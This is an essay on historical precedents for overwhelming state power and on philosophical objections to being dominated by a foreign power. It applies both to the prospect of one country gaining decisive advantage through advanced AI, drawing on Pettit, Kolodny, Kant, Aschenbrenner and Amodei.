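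India had several catastrophic famines under British rule. The one of 1876–78 followed a drought in the south and west and killed between about 5.5 and 10 million people. The official in charge of relief, Richard Temple, had dealt with a food shortage in Bihar in 1874 by importing large amounts of rice from Burma. Very few people died, but his superiors criticised him for the expense. In 1877 he set the ration for men on relief works at about a pound of grain a day plus a small coin. Meanwhile, the government let merchants export some 320,000 tonnes of wheat, enough to feed about 1.6 million people for a year at 200 kilos per person.

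Historians disagree about how much the British were to blame for famine deaths in colonial India. In *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), Mike Davis argues that the government's faith in free markets turned droughts into mass death, because railways carried grain away from hungry people to those who could pay for it, and officials kept collecting taxes. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy puts more weight on the climate and on a poor state's ignorance of conditions in its villages. He notes that India had famines before the British came, and that they became rare after 1900. The economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found that failed rains caused fewer deaths in districts with railways.

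Railways probably reduced famine in the long run. But Temple's success in 1874 showed that the government could prevent deaths when it was prepared to pay, which makes it hard to believe that the government was helpless three years later.

Scholars also disagree about what caused the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. He argued that people starved because wartime inflation had raised prices beyond what labourers could afford. His critics think crop disease had made the harvest much worse than the official figures suggest. Either way, the British war cabinet refused many of the requests for ships to bring in grain. Sen also observed that no famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because the government would have to answer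 to the victims. The war cabinet answered to the Parliament in London, and the people starving in Bengal had no vote in its elections.

The main limit on British power in India was the burden of using it. After the rebellion of 1857, the British stopped annexing the princely states, which kept about two fifths of the territory, and never again let Indian soldiers outnumber British ones so heavily. Criticism of the famine of 1876–78 led to written rules for famine relief in the 1880s, although millions more died in famines around the turn of the century. Walt (2026), in *The Predatory Hegemon*, remarks that some possessions and clients of past empires cost more to acquire and defend than they yielded.

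Moral concern could also lead a strong state to help outsiders. Britain abolished its own slave trade in 1807, then used its navy for sixty years to suppress other countries' slave trades. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that this cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year. They attribute the effort to the influence of religious campaigners on a closely divided Parliament. It is probably the best historical example of a very strong state accepting large costs for the sake of foreigners, though Britain continued to rule India throughout.

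### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For most of that time, the American arsenal was tiny. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, it held two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and about fifty in mid-1948. None was kept assembled. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and only about thirty aircraft could carry them.

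The Soviet Union had the largest army in Europe. *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro's winter 2011–12 article on whether a world with one great power is peaceful, does not count these years as unipolar for this reason. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. It expected that the Soviet Union would not surrender and could still overrun much of Western Europe. The United States therefore had a monopoly on atomic weapons but not a decisive strategic advantage.

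In June 1946 the American government offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect every country. States that broke the rules would be punished, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape punishment. The United States would hand over its bombs once the system was working.

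The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which all states would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and controls would follow. It also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union did not consent.

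Some historians blame Baruch, who had added the rule about the veto to a milder draft. He also asked the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States kept its bombs, and in July the United States tested two more in the Pacific. Others doubt that any version could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and his regime depended on secrecy. Baruch's defenders can also say that the sequence the Soviets proposed was no fairer, since the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

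### Proposals to attack the Soviet Union

Several prominent people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in a January 1946 memorandum that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. Winston Churchill, then out of office, urged the Western powers in 1948 to force a settlement with the Soviet Union while they still had the advantage.

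The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the most surprising member of this group, because he had gone to prison for his pacifism in the First World War and later led the campaign for British nuclear disarmament. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the United States should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. He expected the threat to work, but in a letter of May 1948 he accepted that a war might devastate Western Europe and wrote that it would still be worth it, because it would end communism and establish a world government. He later denied having held such views, then admitted in a 1959 television interview that he had. Scholars still argue over whether he was recommending a war or only a threat, though anyone who makes a serious threat has to be prepared to carry it out.

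The United States neither attacked nor issued the ultimatum. The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for the first three years. It explains the later years less well, since at the end of 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, and the United States still did not attack. The Soviet army's ability to occupy Western Europe is a better explanation for the whole period. On this account, the United States held back because it feared conventional retaliation.

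Domestic politics and mistaken intelligence probably contributed to American restraint while the United States alone had the atomic bomb. Americans wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. The United States also seemed to have time, because the CIA thought in mid-1949 that the first Soviet bomb would most probably arrive in 1953.

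It is harder to determine how much morality mattered. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald thinks a taboo on nuclear weapons gradually developed after Hiroshima, and President Truman was horrified by the thought of killing more civilians, though he had used the bomb on two cities in 1945. NSC-68, the secret policy paper his advisers wrote in 1950, warned that atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet Union capitulate, and added that a surprise attack would be "repugnant" to many Americans. Because the practical and moral reasons both weighed against attacking, this case doesn't show what the government would have done if an attack had been sure to succeed.

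### Was American primacy peaceful?

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no rival of comparable strength. Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that American primacy would last and be peaceful, though many scholars expected new rivals to appear soon. In Wohlforth's view, the American lead was so large that no other major power could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none would try. Weaker states would side with it because they would lose too much by opposing it. The United States would also have the means and the motive to settle quarrels among other states, and the main danger was that it might lose interest.

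Monteiro accepts that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but he expects wars between that power and weak states. During the Cold War, a small country in conflict with the United States could turn to the Soviet Union. After 1991 it had no such protector and could not be sure what the Americans intended, even if they seemed content with the existing order. It might submit or try to protect itself by building up its forces, ideally with nuclear weapons. The United States would then have to let it succeed or go to war. If the Americans withdrew from a region instead, he expects the states there to fight one another.

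He supports this with a count of years at war. The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59%, whereas great powers spent 16% of their time at war in the Cold War and 18% between 1816 and 1945. The arithmetic is correct, as the 13 years are 1991 (Kuwait), 1999 (Kosovo) and 2001 to 2011 (Afghanistan, with Iraq overlapping). But the Cold War figure averages the United States with the Soviet Union, which fought very little by this measure, and the result changes a lot with the method of counting.

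| Method | 1946–1989 | 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Monteiro's share of great-power years at war | 16% | 59% |
| American years at war only | 30% | 59% |
| The same, with Afghanistan and Iraq counted only for the year of each invasion | 30% | 18% |
| New American wars per decade | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The second and third rows count Korea (1950–53) and Vietnam (1965–73) as America's Cold War conflicts. The third also follows an objection by Wohlforth (2012), who points out that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq soon became campaigns against insurgents on behalf of recognised governments. Monteiro's theory is about conflicts between states, so it does not obviously explain why those campaigns lasted so long. Monteiro's finding that the United States started fighting more often after the Cold War holds under every method, although it is based on two wars during the Cold War and four after it.

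Wohlforth also thinks Monteiro is measuring the wrong thing. He calls the period after 1990 the most peaceful on record, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths or the chance that any given person would die in a war, and he describes Monteiro's statistics as a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". That is a strong reply about the safety of the average person. But a dominant state can do great harm to a few countries that defy it even when average violence is low. In Iraq, well over 100,000 civilians died violently between 2003 and 2011.

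The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted more deaths from organised violence in 2022 than in any year since 1994, mainly because of the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine. This counts against Wohlforth's argument only if the world was still unipolar then. He and Stephen Brooks argued in 2023 that it was, while a reply on the Cato Institute's website called unipolarity "an artifact of the past".

Outsiders could also suffer from American indifference. Eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, and the United States soon left Somalia. When the genocide in Rwanda began the following April, the Security Council, with American support, cut the UN force there from about 2,500 soldiers to 270. At least half a million people died. Voters' dislike of casualties had kept the United States from an intervention that might have saved many Rwandans.

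Fear of retaliation has influenced which countries the strongest state attacks. Monteiro distinguishes major powers, which can deter even the strongest state, from minor powers, which cannot. He counts North Korea as a major power because it has nuclear weapons. The United States negotiated with North Korea but invaded Iraq, which turned out to have no nuclear weapons.

### Can a leading state tie its own hands?

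In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) gives a hopeful account of American power. He studies what the winners of major wars do with their sudden advantage. They can dominate other states, withdraw, or build institutions that bind everyone, including themselves. He thinks the United States largely built such institutions after 1945, when it helped create the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and NATO.

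Ikenberry explains this as a bargain. Weaker states fear that the leader will exploit or abandon them. If it accepts limits on its use of power, they have less reason to resist and will commit to an order that favours it. The leader gives up some gains now in return for an arrangement that lasts and is easier to maintain. Institutions that bind the leader in this way "limit the returns to power", much as a constitution ensures that the loser of an election does not lose everything. He expects the bargain to be more attractive the more unequal the states are, and more credible between democracies.

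His main evidence is that Western Europe and Japan did not turn against the United States after the Cold War, when they no longer needed its protection from the Soviet Union. He also thinks these institutions helped persuade Soviet leaders that they could safely accept a united Germany in NATO.

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that binding institutions really limit a hegemon, and a good deal of evidence supports him. The United States has a veto in the Security Council and enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block major decisions, and Ikenberry himself writes that it tried to remain as unencumbered as possible. In 2003 it invaded Iraq after failing to get the Security Council's approval. Walt argues more simply that American leaders treated allies well during the Cold War because they needed them against the Soviet Union. He thinks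 the United States became careless about other countries' concerns once it had no powerful opponent, and that under Trump it exploits allies as readily as adversaries. His examples include threats to annex Greenland and a 40% tariff on Brazil, imposed in a failed attempt to get its former president pardoned.

Ikenberry has become more pessimistic too. In *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben 2026), a February interview, he said that the Trump administration was trying to dismantle the liberal international order and that the order's collapse had become more likely. He still considers its institutions hard to destroy. For example, the president cannot formally withdraw the United States from NATO without an act of Congress, though he can weaken the alliance from within. But other countries now know that American voters may choose such a president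 again, which makes any future American commitment less believable.

The evidence suggests that institutions discourage strong states from mistreating fellow members, and do much less to protect countries outside them. They did not stop the Iraq war, but they may help explain why France and Germany could oppose it without serious consequences.

### What carries over to AI

Ikenberry's bargain works because both sides have something to trade. The leading state wants cooperation and an order that will still suit it after its power declines. A permanently dominant state would not expect to decline and might need little cooperation. His claim that greater inequality makes restraint more attractive may therefore hold only up to the point where weaker states have nothing left to offer.

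In India, the British needed local soldiers and taxpayers, which gave them a reason to avoid provoking rebellion. Colonists who mainly wanted land were often more murderous. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, General Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops in 1904 to kill the Herero people or drive them out. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had opposed destroying them, partly because the colony needed their labour. Berlin withdrew the order after two months, but most of the Herero died, many of thirst in the desert and others in camps. A dominant state with robots would not need foreigners' labour, so it would lack Leutwein's economic reason to spare them, although it might also have no use for their land.

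The important difference between the American atomic monopoly and AI dominance is what an attack would involve. Truman could have used his advantage only by killing enormous numbers of civilians, and the Soviet army could have struck back in Europe. A country with much better AI might be able to disable a rival's data centres or weapons without killing many people. Its leaders would then have fewer moral scruples about attacking, and perhaps less fear of retaliation. They might also know far more about their rival's progress than the CIA knew about the Soviet Union's in 1949.

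American primacy after 1991 is the most recent case, but Russia and China could always deter an attack, so it was never dominance in the strict sense. Monteiro says his theory would no longer apply if the leading state became able to disarm every other state in a first strike. Wohlforth's argument is also about a world of independent states. We can therefore learn little from either about how a country would behave if nobody could retaliate.

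Writers can easily pick a precedent to fit their conclusion. On American dominance, they can cite the Iraq war if they fear it or the reconstruction of West Germany and Japan if they welcome it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the AI race with the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when both superpowers had the bomb, and concludes that arms control is needed. A comparison with the earlier years, when only the United States had the bomb, would have raised different questions, such as whether the leader should strike its rivals or share the technology. It would be fairer to list every state that gained a very large lead before looking at how each one behaved, but the list would be short and historians would disagree about which states belong on it.

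The three cases here are a biased sample, since two concern the same country and none concerns China. The obvious Chinese precedent is the tribute that neighbouring rulers in East Asia paid to the emperor, but Walt notes that scholars disagree about whether this system was consistently exploitative. Even if they agreed, an imperial court's conduct would be weak evidence of how the Communist Party would behave, just as Britain's conduct in India is weak evidence of how a future American president would behave.

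## What is wrong with living under a foreign power that treats you well?

In two imagined futures for Kenya, Kenyans are as rich as the Swiss are today, vote in fair elections and say what they like. In the first, no other country could end this without a long, hard fight. In the second, a foreign government could switch off Kenya's power grid or replace its president in an afternoon, and nobody could stop it. It has never done so and has no plans to. Many people feel that the Kenyans in the second future have lost something. Their share of wealth and the liberties they use from day to day are the same in both futures, so neither can be what they have lost.

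Republicans (in the philosophical sense, not the American party) think these Kenyans have lost their freedom. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defends the view that people are unfree if anyone has unchecked power over their important choices, even if that power is never used. Others would object that the Kenyans have no say in the foreign government's decisions, no real self-government or no equal standing. These are good arguments if such things matter in themselves. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go might worry that the foreign government will change, but would see nothing wrong with its power as such.

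### The kindly master

The republican idea of freedom comes from Rome. In the Groupe d'études géopolitiques interview *What Is Republicanism* (2024), Pettit explains that the Romans thought a slave was subjected simply because he had a master, even if the master never interfered. A citizen was free because the law protected him in the choices central to human life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a master who may legally whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is only the absence of interference, his slaves are freer than those of a cruel master, and a slave becomes freer as he gets better at pleasing his master. Republican theorists reject both conclusions. The slave who pleases his master has an easier life, but he still needs permission for everything he does. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person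 and Society*, therefore equates freedom with not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

In his 2026 paper, Pettit says someone interferes with your choice if they remove an option, replace it with a worse one by attaching a penalty, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. They dominate you in that choice if they can interfere more or less at will. An employer who could fire you for your political opinions dominates you even if he lets you express them.

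Pettit asks for protection of basic liberties rather than every trivial choice. These liberties include speaking, moving house, managing your own affairs and getting access to material resources. People have enough protection if they pass what he calls the eyeball test, meaning they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to their power.

Some things a dominant state might do would not count as domination on this definition. The philosopher Niko Kolodny remarks in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025) that refusing to give someone a lift does not seem to interfere with their choice. Refusing to sell a foreign country your best AI may be similar. Switching off a model that its hospitals already use is harder to classify, and disabling its power grid is plainly interference. The cut-off of June 2026 is therefore a less clear example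 of domination than a cyberweapon that a state keeps ready but never uses. Still, Pettit thinks that people who lack essential resources are exposed to domination, because others can exploit their need. A state that was the only source of an essential medicine could dominate foreigners just by being able to withhold it.

### From slaves to states

The republican argument against national dominance has three premises and a conclusion:

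1. People are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their basic liberties, whether or not they use it.
2. Whoever has such power over a state also has it over the people who live there.
3. A dominant state would have such power over every other state.
4. Outsiders would therefore be unfree, even if the dominant state never harmed them.

The argument extends from states to their people because a constitution protects citizens only as long as every stronger power lets it stand. Kenya's constitution, for example, protects a Kenyan journalist from her own government only on that condition. Meine's *Free States for Free Citizens* quotes the historian Quentin Skinner as writing that "it is only possible to be free in a free state". Joseph Priestley made a similar point about the American colonies in 1769. Britain governed them lightly, but he thought the power that made the colonists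 pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

Pettit applies the idea to whole peoples in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*. He wants a world in which no people is dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational company. In *What is a Free State*, Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni argue that the unchecked power that comes with globalisation lets both states and private bodies dominate weaker states. Their point about private bodies would also apply to AI companies.

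Republicans disagree about which states have a right to complain. Pettit gives this right only to representative states, which are fit to speak for their people. Gädeke (2016) criticises this restriction in *The Domination of States*, arguing that anyone who dominates a state also dominates its people, because the people lose the power to decide what kind of state to have. In her view, more freedom for individuals would not justify this. For instance, if a dominant America overthrew North Korea's government, North Koreans might become much freer in their daily lives, but they could set up a new government only on terms that America accepted.

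A state could come to dominate without doing anything wrong, perhaps just by growing faster than the rest. Pettit thinks people can still have a complaint even if nobody is to blame, addressed to whoever can put things right.

He also holds that an agent must know about its power in order to dominate. A government that did not realise that its companies' AI could disable every foreign army would not yet dominate anyone. It would start dominating once it found out, though people abroad might not notice any difference.

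### Having no say

Many supporters of democracy believe that people should be able to influence decisions that affect them. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) discusses this as a rule for deciding who belongs in a democracy. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces its appeal to a basic intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. A dominant state could make such decisions about everyone alive, though most people would have no vote in it.

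Robert Goodin points out in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* that who is affected depends on what is decided, and even on which proposals get considered. The principle therefore has to include everyone who might be affected, so nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. This sounds absurd if it means that Peruvians should vote on Swiss school timetables. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* concludes that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that the principle then cannot serve its original purpose of drawing the boundaries of democratic communities. If the right to vote depends on people's interests, it is also not obvious that votes should be equal, because some people have more at stake than others.

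Goodin's reading of the principle is least absurd when applied to a dominant state. Peruvians have no stake in American school timetables, but they have a large stake in whether the United States disables a data centre in Lima. The principle gives them a good claim to some say in decisions of that kind, but not to a vote for the governor of Ohio.

A narrower principle would give a vote only to people subject to the law in question. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of this principle, and think that version should be treated as part of the wider one. Under the narrower principle, outsiders have no claim to a vote if the dominant state leaves them alone. But if that state forbids everyone else to train large AI models and enforces the ban, it is making law for the whole world, and both principles support outsiders'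 claim to a vote.

Outsiders might consent to foreign power, and some small countries have done something similar. The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau leave their defence to the United States under agreements that also bring them money and let their citizens live and work in America. Each can end its agreement, although some of the defence terms would continue. A country only really consents if it could have refused. Even then, agreeing to permanent dominance would be different, because neither the people who agreed nor their grandchildren could change their minds.

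### Losing self-government

A people can also object that it no longer governs itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical colony whose imperial ruler hardly governs it. The colony wins independence, and its new government passes more laws and interferes more in people's lives than the empire did. Most people would still say the country has become freer. The *Accra Evening News*, which Kwame Nkrumah founded in 1948 to campaign for an independent Ghana, had the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity".

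Giving people a vote in the dominant state would not resolve this complaint. If Kenya joined the United States, its 57 million people would make up about 14% of the enlarged country. They would have a say in everything it did, but other Americans could outvote them on how to run Kenya.

A benign dominant state would probably let other peoples decide most things for themselves, including their schools, taxes and marriage laws, but it would keep the final decision on weapons and advanced AI. This would be a partial loss of self-government, and many countries have accepted partial losses. Members of the European Union follow common trade rules that their own parliaments cannot overturn. But they vote on those rules, and a member can leave, as Britain did.

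### Equal standing and the right to reasons

Citizens of a democracy can require their government to explain itself. Republican political theorists want officials to give public reasons for their decisions, every group to have opportunities to challenge those decisions, and official bodies to hear the objections. Outsiders can ask a dominant state for reasons, but it does not have to answer. When the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models, Britain had to ask for an exemption as a favour.

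The German philosopher Rainer Forst treats the right to justification as the basis of justice. In his view, nobody should have to live under power that its holders cannot justify to them. A generous foreign government might choose to explain all its decisions, but the people under its power would have no right to those explanations, and it could stop giving them.

Kolodny makes a related argument about rank, although he is one of republicanism's main critics. He thinks "domination" conflates two different concerns, protection from invasion and objections to social hierarchy. In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, he argues that people have a claim not to be set beneath others. Only human beings can rank above or below one another, so a Kenyan cannot be inferior to the United States, but she might be inferior to Americans. Kolodny says that if everyone has the same opportunity to influence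 a decision, nobody can claim to be subordinate to another person because that person had more influence. A Kenyan under American dominance could make that claim about any American voter, because she would not have the same opportunity.

This argument is weaker against a dominant state that leaves other countries alone. As Pettit reads Kolodny, power makes the weaker party inferior only if the stronger party uses or welcomes that power, or the weaker party submits to it. Pettit thinks this gets Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* wrong. Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. If he treated her well and regretted having that power, Kolodny would have to say that her problem was solved, even though the law had not changed. Similarly, a dominant state that neither used nor welcomed its power would not make outsiders inferior unless they submitted to it. Kolodny could reply that a state must use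 its power to stay dominant, at least against countries that try to catch up.

### Kant's objection to universal monarchy

In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of a 1795 essay, Immanuel Kant admitted that war always threatens in a world of separate states, but he preferred that world to one in which a single power absorbed all the others and became a "universal monarchy". He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so such a monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", stifle the seeds of good and finally collapse into anarchy.

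Kant thought every state would like to secure peace by ruling the whole world, but that differences of language and religion prevent peoples from merging. He thought despotism brings peace only by weakening everyone, in what he called "the burial ground of freedom". He hoped instead for a peace that rested on a balance between lively competitors.

Kant's claim that distance weakens the law made sense when news travelled by horse and sailing ship. AI might let one government watch and police the whole planet, and machine translation could make language less of an obstacle. If so, a universal despotism would not collapse into anarchy as Kant expected, which makes the prospect worse. His argument applies less directly to a dominant state that lets other countries keep their own governments. Those countries would remain outside a universal monarchy, but only because the dominant state allowed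 them to.

A world government in which everyone votes would be different. Kant himself wrote earlier in the essay that reason calls for a world republic, though he settled for a league because he thought states would refuse anything more. Nobody would be an outsider in such a republic. The vote would still give each person very little power. If every pattern of other people's votes is equally likely, the chance that one vote among *n* decides an election between two candidates is roughly

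√(2 / (π × *n*))

In a world election with six billion adult voters, one person's chance of casting the deciding vote would be about one in 97,000 if everyone else voted at random, and it would usually be far lower in real elections. An outsider under national dominance has no chance. This difference is tiny for any one person but enormous for people collectively, because a majority of the world's voters could remove a world government, while the 96% of humanity outside the United States could not vote out an American government even if they all agreed.

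World democracy would not remove all of Kant's worries. A country such as Iceland, with about 400,000 people, could lose every vote that mattered to it. If the world government became oppressive, nobody could emigrate or get help from abroad. The republican argument against national dominance therefore does not by itself justify a world state.

### If only welfare matters

A utilitarian, who judges outcomes only by how well people's lives go, would say the two Kenyas are equally good, and can explain why many of us disagree. Real masters have nearly always hurt people, so we remain suspicious of the imaginary master even when told he never will. The escaped slave Frederick Douglass wrote that he hated slavery itself, "not its mere incidents". But he had suffered those incidents, so we can't learn from his testimony how slavery would seem to somebody who hadn't.

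I doubt that anyone has a decisive answer to this. If the utilitarian is right, the conclusion changes, because domination is then bad only for the risk it creates. That risk could still be large. A dominant state with a 1% chance each year of coming under a cruel government would have about a 39% chance of doing so at least once in fifty years, and an 87% chance in two hundred. But an independent Kenya would also face dangers from its neighbours and its own rulers, and Kenyans might be safer overall under a dominant state that prevented wars.

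A more moderate critic thinks freedom matters but so do other things. Parents, for example, have a lot of unchecked power over their children, yet family life is usually good for the children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a relationship can be good as a whole without being good in every part. Laws that gave children rights made family life better by limiting parents' power. Colonial governments often compared their subjects to children. Even if the comparison were fair, people in other countries under permanent dominance would never become independent the way children do when they grow up.

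A moderate critic can agree that something is wrong with benign dominance and still prefer it to a bad alternative. A Kenyan, for example, might reasonably choose to be rich under a foreign power rather than poor and independent.

### Power or probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that non-domination is just secure non-interference. In their view, how free you are depends on which combinations of actions are open to you and how likely others are to prevent them. Real slaves are very unfree, even under a mild master, because he might change his mind and because they cannot both do as they please and stop flattering him. A master who was certain never to interfere, whatever his slaves did, would not make them less free.

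Republicans reply that interference can become unlikely because the master becomes a better person or because he has less power over his slaves, and that only the second change gives the slaves freedom. Pettit says that people have less reason to worry when interference is unlikely, but still have a reason to object to the power itself. His distinction makes the disagreement clear but would not persuade Carter or Kramer. Some republicans also give probability a role. Laborde's *Being Free, Feeling Free* (2024) describes people as unfree if they are subject to a risk of arbitrary interference.

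Outsiders would usually be less free on Carter and Kramer's view too, because a state that wants to remain dominant has to stop others from catching up. If Kenya tried to build its own frontier AI or an army strong enough to resist, the dominant state would almost certainly intervene. Kenyans would lose these options even if they never tried to use them. But this is a much smaller loss than the one republicans describe, which affects every basic liberty. Carter and Kramer's objection thus mainly weakens the complaint about freedom. It would remove the complaint only if the dominant state could stay ahead without stopping anyone and could be trusted never to interfere for other reasons.

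### Would the argument make everyone unfree?

Kolodny and Thomas Simpson think the republican argument implies too much. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, then everyone is always unfree, because your neighbours could overpower you if they all joined together, and so could countless other groups. No law or constitution could change this.

Pettit answers that these groups do not yet exist as agents. Your neighbours might combine against you, but they cannot yet interfere as a group. Groups need little organisation to become able to act. Suppose you walk into a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows the others would support him if he told you to leave. They already dominate you, even if nobody says a word.

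Kolodny finds it strange that your freedom should depend on whether the people around you have noticed what they could do together. I think this is a fair criticism of the general theory, since a crowd can organise within minutes. It is much less of a problem for the argument about dominance. A dominant state already has a government and armed forces, and it would know what they could do. Other countries would have to negotiate an alliance before they could threaten Kenya together, and Kenya could seek allies of its own in the meantime. If Kolodny were right, though, the independent Kenyans would not be free in the republican sense either, so lost freedom could not explain the difference between the two futures. The complaints about self-government, equal standing and having no say would be unaffected.

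### Countries that already live under a great power

In December 1989 the United States invaded Panama and removed its ruler within weeks, and nobody could stop it. Many small countries have long been just as unable to stop a stronger power. One might conclude that AI dominance would change little for them, and that people who accept the present world should accept AI dominance too.

Republicans would say that the present world is already unjust, but domination comes in degrees. Panamanians today can appeal to other powers and hope that American power will decline, and the United States would lose soldiers and money if it occupied their country. Permanent dominance would take away that hope and most of their other protection. The change would be greater for people in countries with nuclear weapons, which can now deter any attacker. If the United States became dominant, about two in five people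 worldwide would lose this protection, most of them in India and China. The existence of great powers today therefore affects how much worse off dominance would leave each country, but it does not make dominance acceptable.

### Is a constitution at home enough?

The dominant state might have elections, independent courts and a free press. These would check its power, so someone could argue that it would not dominate anybody.

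Republican theorists have two accounts of what makes power unchecked, or "arbitrary". On the first, power is not arbitrary if it is controlled by effective rules that everyone concerned knows. On the second, the people under the power must also share in controlling it. Pettit illustrates the second with Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. Bob can keep her from drinking, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. A dominant state with a good constitution is more like a Bob who has taken the key and answers only to his own family. Even if his family are decent people who stop him from abusing his position, Andrea still depends on them.

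If control has to be shared, the dominant state's own constitution can never be enough for people who have no part in it. It could be enough in principle if effective rules are sufficient, but it would have to bind the state as firmly abroad as at home. Neither candidate's constitution does this today. The US Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the constitution, though it had earlier made an exception for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. China's constitution commits the state to protecting the lawful rights of foreigners within Chinese territory, and the country's courts answer to the Communist Party.

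Domestic checks on the dominant country's government would still make abuse less likely. That matters a great deal to utilitarians and to anyone who measures freedom by how likely interference is. A dominant America could go further and amend its constitution to give everyone in the world rights against its government. A Kenyan could then sue in an American court, but Americans could later repeal the amendment without her consent.

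## Would dominance by a democracy be acceptable if the alternative were an autocracy?

Some people who dislike any country dominating the world still hope that the United States will reach superintelligence before China. Their argument gives outsiders a fairly good reason to prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance, but it is a much weaker reason for any country to seek dominance, because the attempt could start a war, produce AI that nobody controls or end democracy in the winning country. Preferring American dominance also wouldn't oblige outsiders to accept it.

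### The case for a democratic victory

The argument for accepting dominance by a democracy starts from the claim that superintelligence will give some state a decisive advantage, whatever anyone does. An autocracy would use this advantage to crush opposition at home and perhaps to conquer other countries, and its rule might never end. A democracy that won would keep its elections and courts and treat other countries decently. So even people who can't vote in that democracy should hope it wins.

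Aschenbrenner defends most of this in *Situational Awareness*. He writes that China's Communist Party has put a million Uyghurs in camps, crushed a free Hong Kong and spoken of taking Taiwan by force. He accepts that the Party might leave other countries alone if it had superintelligence, but does not want anyone to depend on that. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he bases his case on trust in institutions that let people compete, experiment and correct their mistakes, not on Americans having better values.

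He also thinks a large lead would make AI safer. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, could pause for six months to check that it can control its systems. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a deal. If they accepted limits on dangerous AI, it would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs.

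In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries and gain a lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would use this lead for military superiority and share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that supported it. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Cold War ended. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, he wrote that keeping millions of chips from China would make the world unipolar for a while, and that the advantage might last because AI could help build better AI.

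In his 2026 essays, Amodei still supports the coalition but worries more about its members. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, ranks democracies that are competitive in AI as the second most serious threat, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies such as his own. He compares these democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and never for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. By June he also wanted binding regulation. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block the release of models that fail independent safety tests.

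Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, so Amodei has a commercial interest in parts of this argument. But he has also asked for rules that would bind his own company.

### Does anyone have to win?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They point out that such an advantage would require very sudden progress and a way around nuclear deterrence. If progress is slower, no country will necessarily become dominant, and the case for dominance by a democracy fails because it assumes that one will.

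Racing could make a winner more likely. Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese government to commit fully once it sees American companies earning enormous sums from AI and building trillion-dollar computing clusters. By his account, American effort would help bring China into the race. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that in a race between the two countries "the only winners will be machines", so he calls the coalition strategy a delusion that would harm American security.

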